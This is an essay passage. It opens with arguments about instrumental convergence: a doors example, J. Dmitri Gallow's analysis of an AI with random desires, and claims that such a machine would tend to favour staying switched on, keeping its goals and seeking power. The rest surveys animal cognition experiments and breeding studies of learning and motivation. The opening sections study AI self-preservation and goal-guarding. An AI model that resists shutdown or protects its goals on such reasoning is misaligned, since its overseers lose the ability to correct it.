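A small example shows how convergence can arise without any assumption about what a machine wants. Suppose it has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A. The right door leads to a room where it can choose B, C or D. We know nothing about its values, so we give each outcome a value at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each of the four then has a one in four chance of being the best, and the machine will want the right door whenever the best is B, C or D:

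$$P(\text{right door}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

If there are *n* outcomes behind the right door and one behind the left, a random set of values will favour the right door with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). With 99 outcomes on the right, that is 99%. Now suppose that a machine can bring about many different futures if it stays switched on, but only one if it is switched off. Most random sets of values would then favour staying on, even if none of them included a desire to survive.

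The right door's advantage depends on the machine being able to choose among B, C and D once it is through. If chance picked instead, the machine would compare A with the average of the other three. As long as high and low values are equally likely, A would beat that average half the time.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much of Bostrom's list this kind of reasoning supports. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to please Sia, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

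If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Gallow finds that when Sia has more acts to choose from, or makes a series of choices, it tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many cases, acts that preserve its present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

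The biases can also be small. In Gallow's illustration of the bias about chance, Sia picks the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. He stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". More people asked for a number between one and a billion will say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

The bias towards later choices follows the same reasoning as the doors example. Gallow imagines that Sia is offered a different prize each day until it takes one. The best prize is probably not today's, so Sia will probably wait. The same reasoning can favour keeping its desires. Suppose that Sia can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Changing them gives it one outcome, while keeping them gives it the better of two, so, as with the doors, it has a two-in-three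 chance of preferring to keep them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes the idea that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer wants what the goal aimed at, so it isn't neglecting the means to something it wants. That may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that uses its present goal to choose between possible futures would still tend to protect that goal.

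A bias towards having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round, which carries a one in six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with a round of roulette, so if its desires are random, Sia is more likely to play.

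Gallow also objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get many of the things he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. One might answer that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent wants to avoid, so this answer assumes that we already know something about the machine's desires.

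All of this assumes a machine with random desires, which nobody is trying to build. Gallow makes that assumption for the sake of argument, and says it is fair to think a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any one of the other things it might want. In the door example, suppose training has made it 90% likely that the machine values A most. It will then choose the right-hand door only one time in ten, even if there are a thousand outcomes behind it. Gallow's own example is a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would gain nothing by hoarding resources or improving its mind, because that would delay the milk.

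Training could also make an AI more inclined to seek power. A machine trained to run long projects against determined competitors might well end up with final goals for which money, computing power and staying switched on were nearly always useful. The weak biases that Gallow found are therefore not an upper limit on how strongly a real AI would seek power. He concludes that we need empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of language models, and they were studying animals and people long before that.

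## Apes, crows and octopuses: how clever animals reason and what they want

Animals have the only minds besides ours that nobody designed and that we can test. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, so when a chimpanzee reasons like a person, both may have inherited the ability from that ancestor. The ancestors of ravens split from ours more than 300 million years ago, and those of octopuses more than 500 million years ago. If ravens or octopuses solve problems as we do, evolution probably produced the ability more than once, which biologists call convergent evolution.

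If humans, chimpanzees and bonobos inherited an ability from a common ancestor, it evolved only once, so the three species are a single piece of evidence about how minds come to reason that way. Chimpanzees are therefore a poor test of Minsky's claim, but they can show whether an animal that shares much of our reasoning also shares our ends.

### How chimpanzees weigh evidence

At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, chimpanzees had to work out which of two boxes held a piece of apple. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave each animal a clue, let it choose a box, then gave it a clue that favoured the other box and let it choose again. Seeing the apple through a transparent side was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the strong clue came first and to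 change it when the strong clue came second. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025), they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the irrational one across the study's five experiments.

A chimpanzee could manage this by trusting its eyes over its ears, without understanding why one clue is better than another. The last experiment was harder to pass that way. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract about this research, reports that 22 chimpanzees first chose a box because they had seen food through blurry glass or heard a rattle. The experimenter then showed them something that undermined the clue, such as a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a stone that could have made the noise. In comparison trials, the chimpanzees saw a clear screen or a leaf instead. They switched boxes more often after seeing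 the picture or the stone, though neither was direct evidence that the food was in the other box.

According to ScienceAlert, they also noticed when a clue was new, giving more weight to the sound of a second piece of food dropping into a box than to a repeat of a rattle they had already heard.

Jan Engelmann, who worked on the study, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that all this is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. He may be right, but a chimpanzee could also have thought only about the box. If it knows that stones rattle and leaves don't, it can conclude that a stone made the noise without examining its own belief. Even then it would have used the idea of a cause, which Minsky expected every intelligence to need. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and had no part in the work, accepts that the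 chimpanzees reflect but is agnostic about what their reflections consist of, and they may think mainly in pictures.

The conference abstract also reports an experiment with a rival, in which chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the rival had evidence than when only they did. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). Hanna Schleihauf, who led the research, suspects that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they argue, asking each other for reasons and giving them.

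Other animals have done worse on a related problem. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes an experiment by Blakey and colleagues in which one person always indicated the right place to look for a reward and another was right only half the time. When both people then used a new signal, dogs, pigs and two-year-old children did not become warier of the unreliable person. But that task required them to form an opinion of a person over many trials, which the chimpanzees never had to do.

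### Where chimpanzees seem more rational than people

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play against each other on touch screens. Each animal pressed left or right. One, the Matcher, won food if both chose the same side, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they chose different sides. A predictable player loses, so both should mix their choices. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixture is the best available reply to the other's.

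Suppose that a match on the left earns the Matcher three pieces of food and a match on the right only one, while the Mismatcher's winnings are the same on both sides. One might expect the Matcher to favour the left. But if *q* is the probability that the Mismatcher presses right, the Matcher does equally well on either side only when

$$3(1-q) = q, \qquad \text{so } q = 0.75$$

If the Matcher earns four times as much for matching on the left as on the right, the Mismatcher should press right 80% of the time. If the Mismatcher pressed right less often, the Matcher could profit by always pressing left, and the Mismatcher would then have to move back towards the right. So raising the Matcher's reward on one side should change the behaviour of the Mismatcher, whose own rewards have not changed, while the Matcher should go on pressing each side half the time.

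In the games where the theory predicted 75% and 80%, chimpanzee Mismatchers pressed right 73% and 79% of the time. People in Japan and in Bossou, a village in Guinea, also played one of these games. Their choices differed from the equilibrium frequencies by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had much more practice, but they were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues counted only their first 400 trials, the number the people had played.

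A chimpanzee doesn't need to know any game theory to do this. The researchers' statistical model suggests that the chimpanzees adjusted more strongly than people to their opponents' recent moves, though that analysis excluded a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal pressed almost entirely on one side. The researchers offer a possible explanation called the cognitive tradeoff hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors lost some skill at tracking patterns as their brains made room for language. They also note that the experiment deprived the human players of language. Equilibrium play is best only against an opponent who is also near equilibrium, so playing closer to equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean playing better.

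Children also looked less sensible than chimpanzees in Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten's 2005 puzzle-box experiment. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, which did nothing, and then used the stick in a lower hole to get a reward. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step was useless, they mostly skipped it. Three- and four-year-old children still copied it, as *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts, and later studies found the same in children from about 14 months.

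But the children may have been reasoning well about a different goal. A child who wants to do things the way the adult does has a reason to poke the stick into the top hole, while a chimpanzee who only wants the food does not. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on imitation and cooperation, finds no current evidence that apes copy steps they can see are pointless. Copying everything is a good way for children to learn the many customs they have to pick up without anyone being able to show them the purpose, even though it looks wasteful in a laboratory.

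### Apes and the framing of a choice

If apes inherited their reasoning from the same ancestor as we did, they may have inherited some of its faults. One fault in human reasoning is the framing effect, in which people judge the same option differently depending on how it is presented. For example, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled 75% lean than when it is labelled 25% fat.

Krupenye, Rosati and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exhibit human-like framing effects*, offered 23 chimpanzees and 17 bonobos a choice between peanuts and fruit (the sample sizes are from Krupenye's Live Science article, *Apes Make Irrational Economic Decisions*). In one condition, the ape saw one piece of fruit, and if it chose the fruit, it got a bonus piece half the time. In the other, it saw two pieces, but half the time it got only one. The fruit averaged one and a half pieces in both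 conditions, but the apes chose it more often when it came with a possible bonus than with a possible loss.

Kanngiesser and Woike (2016), in *Framing the debate on human-like framing effects in bonobos and chimpanzees*, objected to calling this human-like. The fruit was a gamble and the peanuts were not. In the best-known human experiments, people avoid gambles when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses, but the apes did the opposite. Krupenye and his co-workers meant the kind of framing effect seen with minced beef, in which a favourable description makes a thing more attractive. The apes do resemble us in that way, but less closely than the title of their paper suggests.

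Humans may not have inherited the framing effect from apes. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment in which starlings learned to expect either one pellet of food or seven, then chose between a certain four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. Four is a gain to a bird that expects one and a loss to a bird that expects seven, and the starlings showed an effect comparable to the human one. *Nonhuman gamblers* considers two explanations for the biases that animals share with us: they appeared very early in evolution, or they evolved more than once. If they evolved more than once, many kinds of learner may end up judging outcomes against an expectation, and shared biases would be as good evidence of convergence as shared skills.

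### What a chimpanzee wants from a bargain

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people routinely refuse offers below 20%, and proposers usually offer 40 to 50%.

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had 11 chimpanzees play a version of the game for raisins. The proposer chose one of two trays and pulled it halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it alone for a minute, in which case neither got any raisins. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder.

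When the other tray held five each, proposers still chose the unequal one 75% of the time, and responders refused it in only 5% of those cases. People refuse an unequal offer most often in this situation, when the proposer could have been fair. The chimpanzees showed signs of anger in fewer than 2% of trials, whereas in an earlier experiment the same animals had thrown tantrums or made displays 40% of the time when food was taken from them. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees do not share our sensitivity to fairness.

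In *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013) thought the experiment by Jensen and colleagues had been too unlike the human game. To refuse an offer, responders had to sit still in front of food. They accepted 56% of offers that gave them nothing, though a purely selfish responder would have no reason to do so. Jensen and colleagues had also found that the chimpanzees often pulled when they had nothing to gain. Proctor and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had to wait a minute to refuse accepted most offers, as the chimpanzees had.

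So they replaced the raisins with tokens. One token gave the proposer and the partner three pieces of banana each, and the other gave the proposer five and the partner one. In a preliminary test, with a partner who could do nothing, the four proposers picked the equal token between 0% and 17% of the time. When the partner had to hand the token back before either could eat, they picked it between 58% and 92% of the time. Preschool children also chose more equitably when a partner had control.

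No responder in this experiment, ape or child, ever refused an offer. The responders therefore behaved much like those in 2007, and only the proposers look different. Only two of the four proposers chose the equal token more often than chance. The comparison with adult humans is also shaky, because experiments with older people who are not students have found no difference between games in which responders can refuse and games in which they can't.

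Even if the change was real, it doesn't show that the proposers cared about fairness. One responder spat water at her partner three times and twice hit the mesh between them, and a proposer might share to avoid that. Sharing would then be an instrumental goal.

Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), some responders could take food from a separate supply instead of accepting the offer. Proposers then tended to make fairer offers, and responders refused unequal ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two proposers competed for one responder, and the offers rose over the trials. The apes seem to understand bargaining power quite well, and to be generous when generosity gets them more food.

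People do this too, and a fair offer from a human stranger may be only prudence. But some people will turn down two pounds out of ten to punish a stranger for an unfair division, which gives up money for no material benefit, and nobody has clearly shown an ape doing the same. Researchers also disagree about whether other animals object to getting less than a partner for the same work. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* reports that bonobos do, but it also cites an analysis of experiments on 18 species that found no evidence of the aversion.

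Taken with the experiments on evidence, this suggests that chimpanzees share much of our reasoning but less of our concern for how others fare. They are not indifferent to others, since they help each other in some experiments, hunt together and form alliances. But they are much more willing than most people to take the larger share.

### Bonobos, and the reputation for peace

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated less than two million years ago and are about equally clever, but they treat their own kind differently. Bonobos are more tolerant of each other around food and often spend long periods with neighbouring groups, while chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours. This suggests that intelligence alone does not determine what a mind wants.

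Bonobos and chimpanzees also differ somewhat in their abilities. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave both species a wide range of problems. Bonobos did better on problems about what others see and know, while chimpanzees did better on those involving tools and physical causes. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, Rosati and Hare (2013) found that chimpanzees were more patient than bonobos and more willing to gamble.

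Some of these differences may reflect interest rather than ability. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* notes that wild bonobos rarely use tools to feed, but some captive bonobos have used them at least as well as chimpanzees. Differences in cooperation may also reflect tolerance. Bonobos are better than chimpanzees at working together for food that one animal could seize, but *The founder sociality hypothesis*, a paper on how bonobos became so sociable, reports that chimpanzees perform more like bonobos when paired with partners they tolerate. If a dominant chimpanzee takes all the food, its partner has no reason to help, so the pair can fail a task they both understand.

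Several studies have weakened the view that bonobos are peaceful. Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania. The bonobos had nearly three times as many aggressive encounters as the chimpanzees, mostly with other males. Male chimpanzees were more likely to attack in groups, which may be why they fight less often, since fighting several opponents is dangerous. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* also challenges the old contrast between the species, and *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a kind of event that people once thought bonobos never took part in.

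Chimpanzees regularly, though infrequently, form gangs that kill neighbours, and nobody has reported a similar pattern in bonobos. The two species differ in whom they attack and whom they share with, and neither difference follows from one being cleverer. This fits the view that a mind's goals depend on what shaped it. It also suggests that goals can change quite quickly in evolutionary terms, perhaps because of something as ordinary as how much food there was and how far apart it lay.

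### Ravens and crows

Studying apes can't show whether a mind with a separate history would come to reason like ours. Members of the crow family are better evidence, because our last common ancestor with them was a small reptile-like animal that probably had very little of either group's intelligence.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. They took the box away, later offered the birds a tray of objects that included the stone, and brought the box back 15 minutes after that. The ravens usually took the stone. They also learned to exchange a token for food, and would choose the token even when the exchange was 17 hours away. When the tray included a small treat they could eat at once, they mostly chose the object that would get them a better treat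 later. Great apes had done similar things in earlier experiments.

The ravens might have managed this without thinking about the future. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the birds had already earned food with the stone many times, and could have picked it because they had learned to like it. Johan Lind then simulated such a learner in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). The program raised an object's value whenever that object led to food, and based its choices only on these values. The stone came to be worth more than a small treat, so the simulated animal chose it and waited. Its performance was close to that of the real ravens and apes.

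Lind's result means that the raven experiment can't distinguish foresight from habit, though it doesn't prove that ravens lack foresight. A better test makes the right choice depend on what will happen next. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) showed crows one of several baited devices, offered them five objects five minutes later and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows picked the tool that fitted the device they had seen and left tools that had been useful before. A general preference for useful objects wouldn't explain this, but the crows might have learned a separate rule for each device. The evidence for planning in the crow family is therefore fairly good, though weaker than its proponents claim, and the objections apply equally to apes.

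Crows manage all this with a brain built differently from ours. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of cells. Birds have no such sheet, and the cells in the corresponding part of their brain are mostly arranged in clumps. For decades biologists argued about whether the two structures evolved from the same ancestral one.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 compared how the brains of birds and mammals evolved. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how brain cells develop in chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals both have circuits that process sensory information in similar stages, but the cells in them form at different times and places in the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, in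 *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, the cells that quieten other cells, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Similar circuits therefore seem to have evolved twice, using some of the same types of cell.

These studies examined how chickens process sights and sounds, and nobody has found a circuit for planning in a crow. They support Minsky's sparseness principle at one level, because two lines of animals each evolved the same arrangement. They also show why a crow is not a fully independent case, since it inherited its neurons and much of its brain chemistry from the same early vertebrates as we did.

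### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are the nearest thing on Earth to Minsky's aliens. They are molluscs, related to snails. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cerebral cortex, and about two thirds of them are in its arms.

Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, adapted the marshmallow test that psychologists first gave to children. A cuttlefish faced two transparent chambers. One opened at once and held a piece of raw prawn, which cuttlefish will eat but don't much like. The other held a live shrimp, their favourite, and opened only after a delay. If the cuttlefish took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. All six animals waited when waiting brought them the shrimp, and the longest each would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When they couldn't get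 the shrimp by waiting, they took the prawn. The cuttlefish that could wait longest were also the quickest to learn, in a separate test, that a reward had moved from one signal to another. Chimpanzees show a similar link between patience and learning.

Schnell and colleagues compared how long cuttlefish waited with how long chimpanzees and crows did, but the usual explanations of patience in apes and crows don't fit cuttlefish. Apes and crows make tools, and some crows store food. They also live with others, and an animal may gain by holding back in front of a superior or a mate. Cuttlefish do hardly any of this. Schnell and colleagues suggest that the cuttlefish's restraint comes from hiding. A cuttlefish spends most of its time motionless and camouflaged, and moving to feed exposes it, so it does well to move only for food worth having.

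Octopuses unscrew jars and find their way through mazes, and one species carries coconut shell halves to use as shelter. Most live only a year or two, mostly alone. This is strange on the standard account of intelligence, in which a large brain becomes worth having over a long life of learning from parents and dealing with companions. A young octopus hatches without parents to teach it and has little time to use what it learns.

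*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio et al., 2019) proposes that octopuses evolved both intelligence and short lives after their ancestors lost their nautilus-like shells. Without shells, they could move faster and squeeze into crevices after food, but they were much easier to eat. Flexible behaviour helped them hunt many kinds of prey and hide from many kinds of predator. The same danger made it risky to delay breeding, so evolution also favoured growing up fast and dying young. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because octopuses and their relatives lost their shells long ago and left few fossils of their soft bodies. Octopuses are also not entirely solitary. Divers have watched dozens of them living close together off eastern Australia, where they wrestle over dens and throw silt at each other.

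### What recurs and what does not

Self-control is the most widespread ability in these experiments: apes, crows and cuttlefish will all give up a worse reward for a better one. Apes and members of the crow family have also chosen objects for later use. Both abilities help an animal make good use of limited time and food, which fits Minsky's economics principle. The best evidence on revising beliefs comes from chimpanzees, so they and humans may have inherited that ability from a common ancestor. We won't know until someone runs the same tests on crows.

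Social motives vary much more between species. Chimpanzee males compete for rank and form gangs. Octopuses mostly live alone, and there is little sign that they want company or fairness. People punish strangers for dividing things unfairly, which our closest relatives apparently don't do.

All these animals seek food and avoid danger, but that has little to do with being clever, since natural selection gave those ends to nearly every animal that moves, including worms. It didn't make survival the highest end, even in intelligent animals. After a female octopus lays her eggs, she guards them, stops eating and dies at about the time they hatch. She could still catch a crab as well as before, but her hunting skill no longer serves her ends because they have changed. In Bostrom's terms, her survival was useful for reproduction, and natural selection stopped favoring it once it was no longer useful.

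### Tests that humans design

Experimenters start with a human ability and test whether an animal has it too, as they have done with planning, patience, fairness and weighing evidence. This method can show that animals share a human ability, but it makes their minds look more like ours than they may be, because it misses any abilities no one has thought to test.

The design of a test can make animals look less able than they are. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of 12 apes at first worked out from the visible ends of breadsticks whether the hidden parts were intact. Small changes to the procedure raised the number slightly, but by then the apes might have learned a trick instead of making the inference. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to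 virtual competitors?*, found that 15 chimpanzees failed to use what they had seen of the food preferences of two on-screen rivals. It is hard to say whether the chimpanzees had trouble understanding the rivals' minds or dealing with the screen.

Training also narrows down which animals are tested. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano started with 24 apes, but only nine took part in the bargaining after rounds of training on the apparatus. The training was sensible, since an ape that doesn't understand the apparatus can't show how apes bargain. But it leaves a sample of the apes that are best at puzzles designed by humans and most willing to do them.

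The experiments described here are a poorer guide to animals' motives than to their abilities. Nearly all of them used food as a reward, which works because hungry animals of all kinds will do things to get it. Their ends therefore look alike in the laboratory, where food is the only thing on offer. We know how their ends differ largely from watching them when no one is rewarding them, as Mouginot and colleagues did with male bonobos. This is slow work, and it is much harder with octopuses because they spend most of the day in their dens.

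## Animals bred or engineered to learn faster

Breeders and genetic engineers can change how well animals of one species learn, then check what else has changed. This is closer to an experiment on how intelligence affects motives than comparing species is. A crow and a chimpanzee differ in almost everything else as well, so comparing them can't show the effect of intelligence.

### Rats bred to run a maze

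Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, tried breeding rats for learning ability in 1924, using 82 rats. He mated the best maze-runners with each other and the worst with each other. The two groups' offspring differed clearly, but the gap shrank in the next generation, and Tolman suspected that his maze gave unreliable scores.

His colleague Robert Tryon started again with an automatic maze that had 17 blind alleys. Tryon (1942) describes in *Individual Differences* how 142 rats each ran it 19 times, once a day, for food at the end. He counted wrong turns and bred a "bright" line from the rats that made the fewest and a "dull" line from those that made the most. McClearn (1962) reports in *The Inheritance of Behavior* that by the seventh generation the worst bright rats did about as well as the best dull ones.

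Some people have wondered whether the experimenters' expectations produced the gap. In a 1963 experiment, students got slightly different results from ordinary rats depending on whether they were told the rats were "maze-bright" or "maze-dull". According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview of the research, this effect was tiny and barely significant, and Tryon's maze recorded errors without anyone handling the rats during the test.

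It is less clear what Tryon had bred the rats to do. He warned against the phrase "maze ability" because it suggests a capacity to learn any maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a recent meta-analysis, points out that a rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a series of left and right turns, or by following the scent of earlier rats. When Tolman later gave rats from both lines a chance to take a shortcut in a different maze, about as many dull rats as bright ones took it.

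Tryon had evidence against the simplest of these explanations. After a group of rats had learned the maze, he turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket, rearranged its sections and removed four of them. The rats that had made the fewest errors before these changes mostly still made the fewest. He concluded that they had learned directions and distances within the maze, which is more than memorizing a series of turns but much less than general intelligence.

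### Hunger, water and fear

In 1949 L. V. Searle compared ten rats from each line on 30 measures. In McClearn's summary, the bright rats learned better when working for food, but the dull rats learned better when escaping from water. The bright rats were more active in the maze and less active in an exercise wheel. They were also more fearful in open spaces, while the dull rats were more disturbed by some of the maze's mechanical parts.

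Tryon had selected on a score, and a rat's score depends on more than how well it learns. A hungrier rat has more reason to find the food, and a rat frightened by the apparatus may blunder. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is the sum of learning ability and motivation, and that different genes affect each. If *V*ₐ is the inherited variation in ability and *V*ₘ the inherited variation in motivation, the share of the inherited improvement that comes from better learning is

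$$\frac{V_a}{V_a + V_m}$$

If ability has twice as much inherited variation as motivation, a third of the improvement will be in motivation, but a breeder who sees only the total will not know how much came from each.

Greater intelligence and stronger hunger in the bright line don't fully explain the results from Searle's rats. Together they could account for a smaller lead in the water tests, but the bright rats fell behind the dull ones. The dull rats must have had some advantage there. They may have been more motivated to get out of the water, or their habits may have suited the task better. In an earlier experiment, the bright rats had tended to follow spatial cues and the dull rats visual ones.

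Motivation isn't the whole explanation either. Tolman and Charles Honzik ran unselected rats through a maze 11 times with no food at the end, then 11 times with food. Tryon calculated that the rats' errors in the two periods correlated at 0.67, so many of the rats that did well for food had also done well without it.

Chance is another possibility, because Tryon had only one line of each kind. Descendants of his bright rats had higher activity of cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's chemical messengers, and researchers at Berkeley first thought this helped them learn. They tested this by crossing the two lines and then breeding the hybrids with each other, which reshuffles the genes. Among the grandchildren, rats with more enzyme activity tended to make more errors. Rats bred directly for high enzyme activity also generally learned worse. The bright line's fearfulness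 in open spaces could also be an accident.

Breeding animals for performance on a broader test may change their temperament less. At McGill University, W. R. Thompson bred rats for their performance on a set of maze problems of increasing difficulty, which McClearn considers closer to a human intelligence test. His bright and dull rats were about equally emotional in an open space. The bright rats were slightly keener on food, but that difference could have been due to chance.

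### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues at Uppsala University selected guppies for brain size, regardless of how they did in tests. They had to dissect a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed before killing them. They then kept the young of the parents whose brains were largest or smallest for their body size. They did this in three separate lines in each direction, which makes an accidental association less likely than in Tryon's rats. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, a study of the fishes' eyesight, reports a 13.6% difference in relative brain size after four generations.

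Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task based on number. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) supported that interpretation with a second experiment, in which large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female.

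Larger brains did not help fish with every task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* describes an experiment in which females learned which of two colours led to a reward, and the experimenters then switched the rewarded colour ten times. A fish that grasped the pattern could adapt faster with each switch. The researchers expected large-brained fish to do this better, but brain size did not predict which strategy a fish used.

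The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young. In tests that Kotrschal's group reported in 2014, they also explored an unfamiliar tank more readily and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined. The experimenters had not selected for this calmer temperament, and a fish's temperament could not have affected whether they kept its young.

This makes the learning results harder to interpret, since a calm fish may do better in an experimenter's tank without being any cleverer. Hunger is a less likely explanation, because *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency and growth* found that the large-brained fish were no more inclined to feed. But the males in the maze were looking for a female, and those from the large-brained lines may have been keener to reach her, since *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and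 sexual traits in male guppies* reports that such males had more developed sexual traits.

### Mice with extra NR2B

In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues made mice learn faster by altering the activity of a single gene. The gene makes NR2B, part of the NMDA receptor, which sits where one brain cell receives signals from another. As *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains, the receptor lets calcium into a cell only if a chemical signal arrives while the cell is already active. The receptor can therefore detect when two events happen together, and the calcium starts the changes that link them.

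Receptors containing NR2B stay open longer, and they become less common as a mouse grows up. Tang and Tsien's mice kept making extra NR2B in the forebrain as adults. They remembered objects for longer, formed stronger memories of a place where they had received a shock, and needed fewer attempts to find a hidden platform in a tank of water. Wang, Cui and colleagues later improved the memory of rats in the same way (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

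The mice also responded more strongly to lasting pain. They reacted normally in tests of brief pain. This matters for the memory results, because a mouse that felt shocks more strongly might only seem to have learned more from them. The stronger responses appeared after injury or inflammation. According to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, the mice reacted more than usual in the last phase after an injection of formalin, an irritant, and were unusually sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that causes longer inflammation.

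Breeders did not select these mice for their test scores, so the result does not come from accidentally selecting for motivation. The same receptor is involved in both learning and lasting pain. Ordinary mice also produce more NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in pain, after inflammation, and drugs that block NR2B there make them less sensitive to touch. Lasting pain seems to depend partly on strengthening connections between brain cells, as memory does, so a change that improves memory can also worsen pain.

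### Human cells and human DNA

In 2013 a group at the University of Rochester put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned faster than mice given mouse glia, both in fear-learning tests and in a maze. Their neurons were still mouse neurons, so the experiment is better evidence about what glia do than about what a partly human mouse would want.

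Other researchers study stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in our ancestors. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) examined one called HAR123, which helps control gene activity. The researchers deleted the mouse's own version instead of adding the human one. The mice learned where to go normally but failed to adjust when the cue was moved. They did not differ from other mice in how much they moved about or in a standard anxiety test.

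This is a loss of ability, so it can't show what a gain would do. It does show that a change in DNA can affect one part of learning without an obvious change in temperament, though the results from rats and guppies might have cast doubt on this.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began an experiment in Siberia in which they bred farm foxes solely for how calmly they reacted to people. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues tested cubs from this line. A person hid food under one of two containers, then pointed and looked at the right one. The tame cubs used the gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than fox cubs from a line not bred for tameness.

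Breeding for temperament therefore seemed to have improved a narrow cognitive skill. *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* reviews such comparisons and reports that domesticated animals do better than their wild relatives when the clue comes from a person, but not otherwise.

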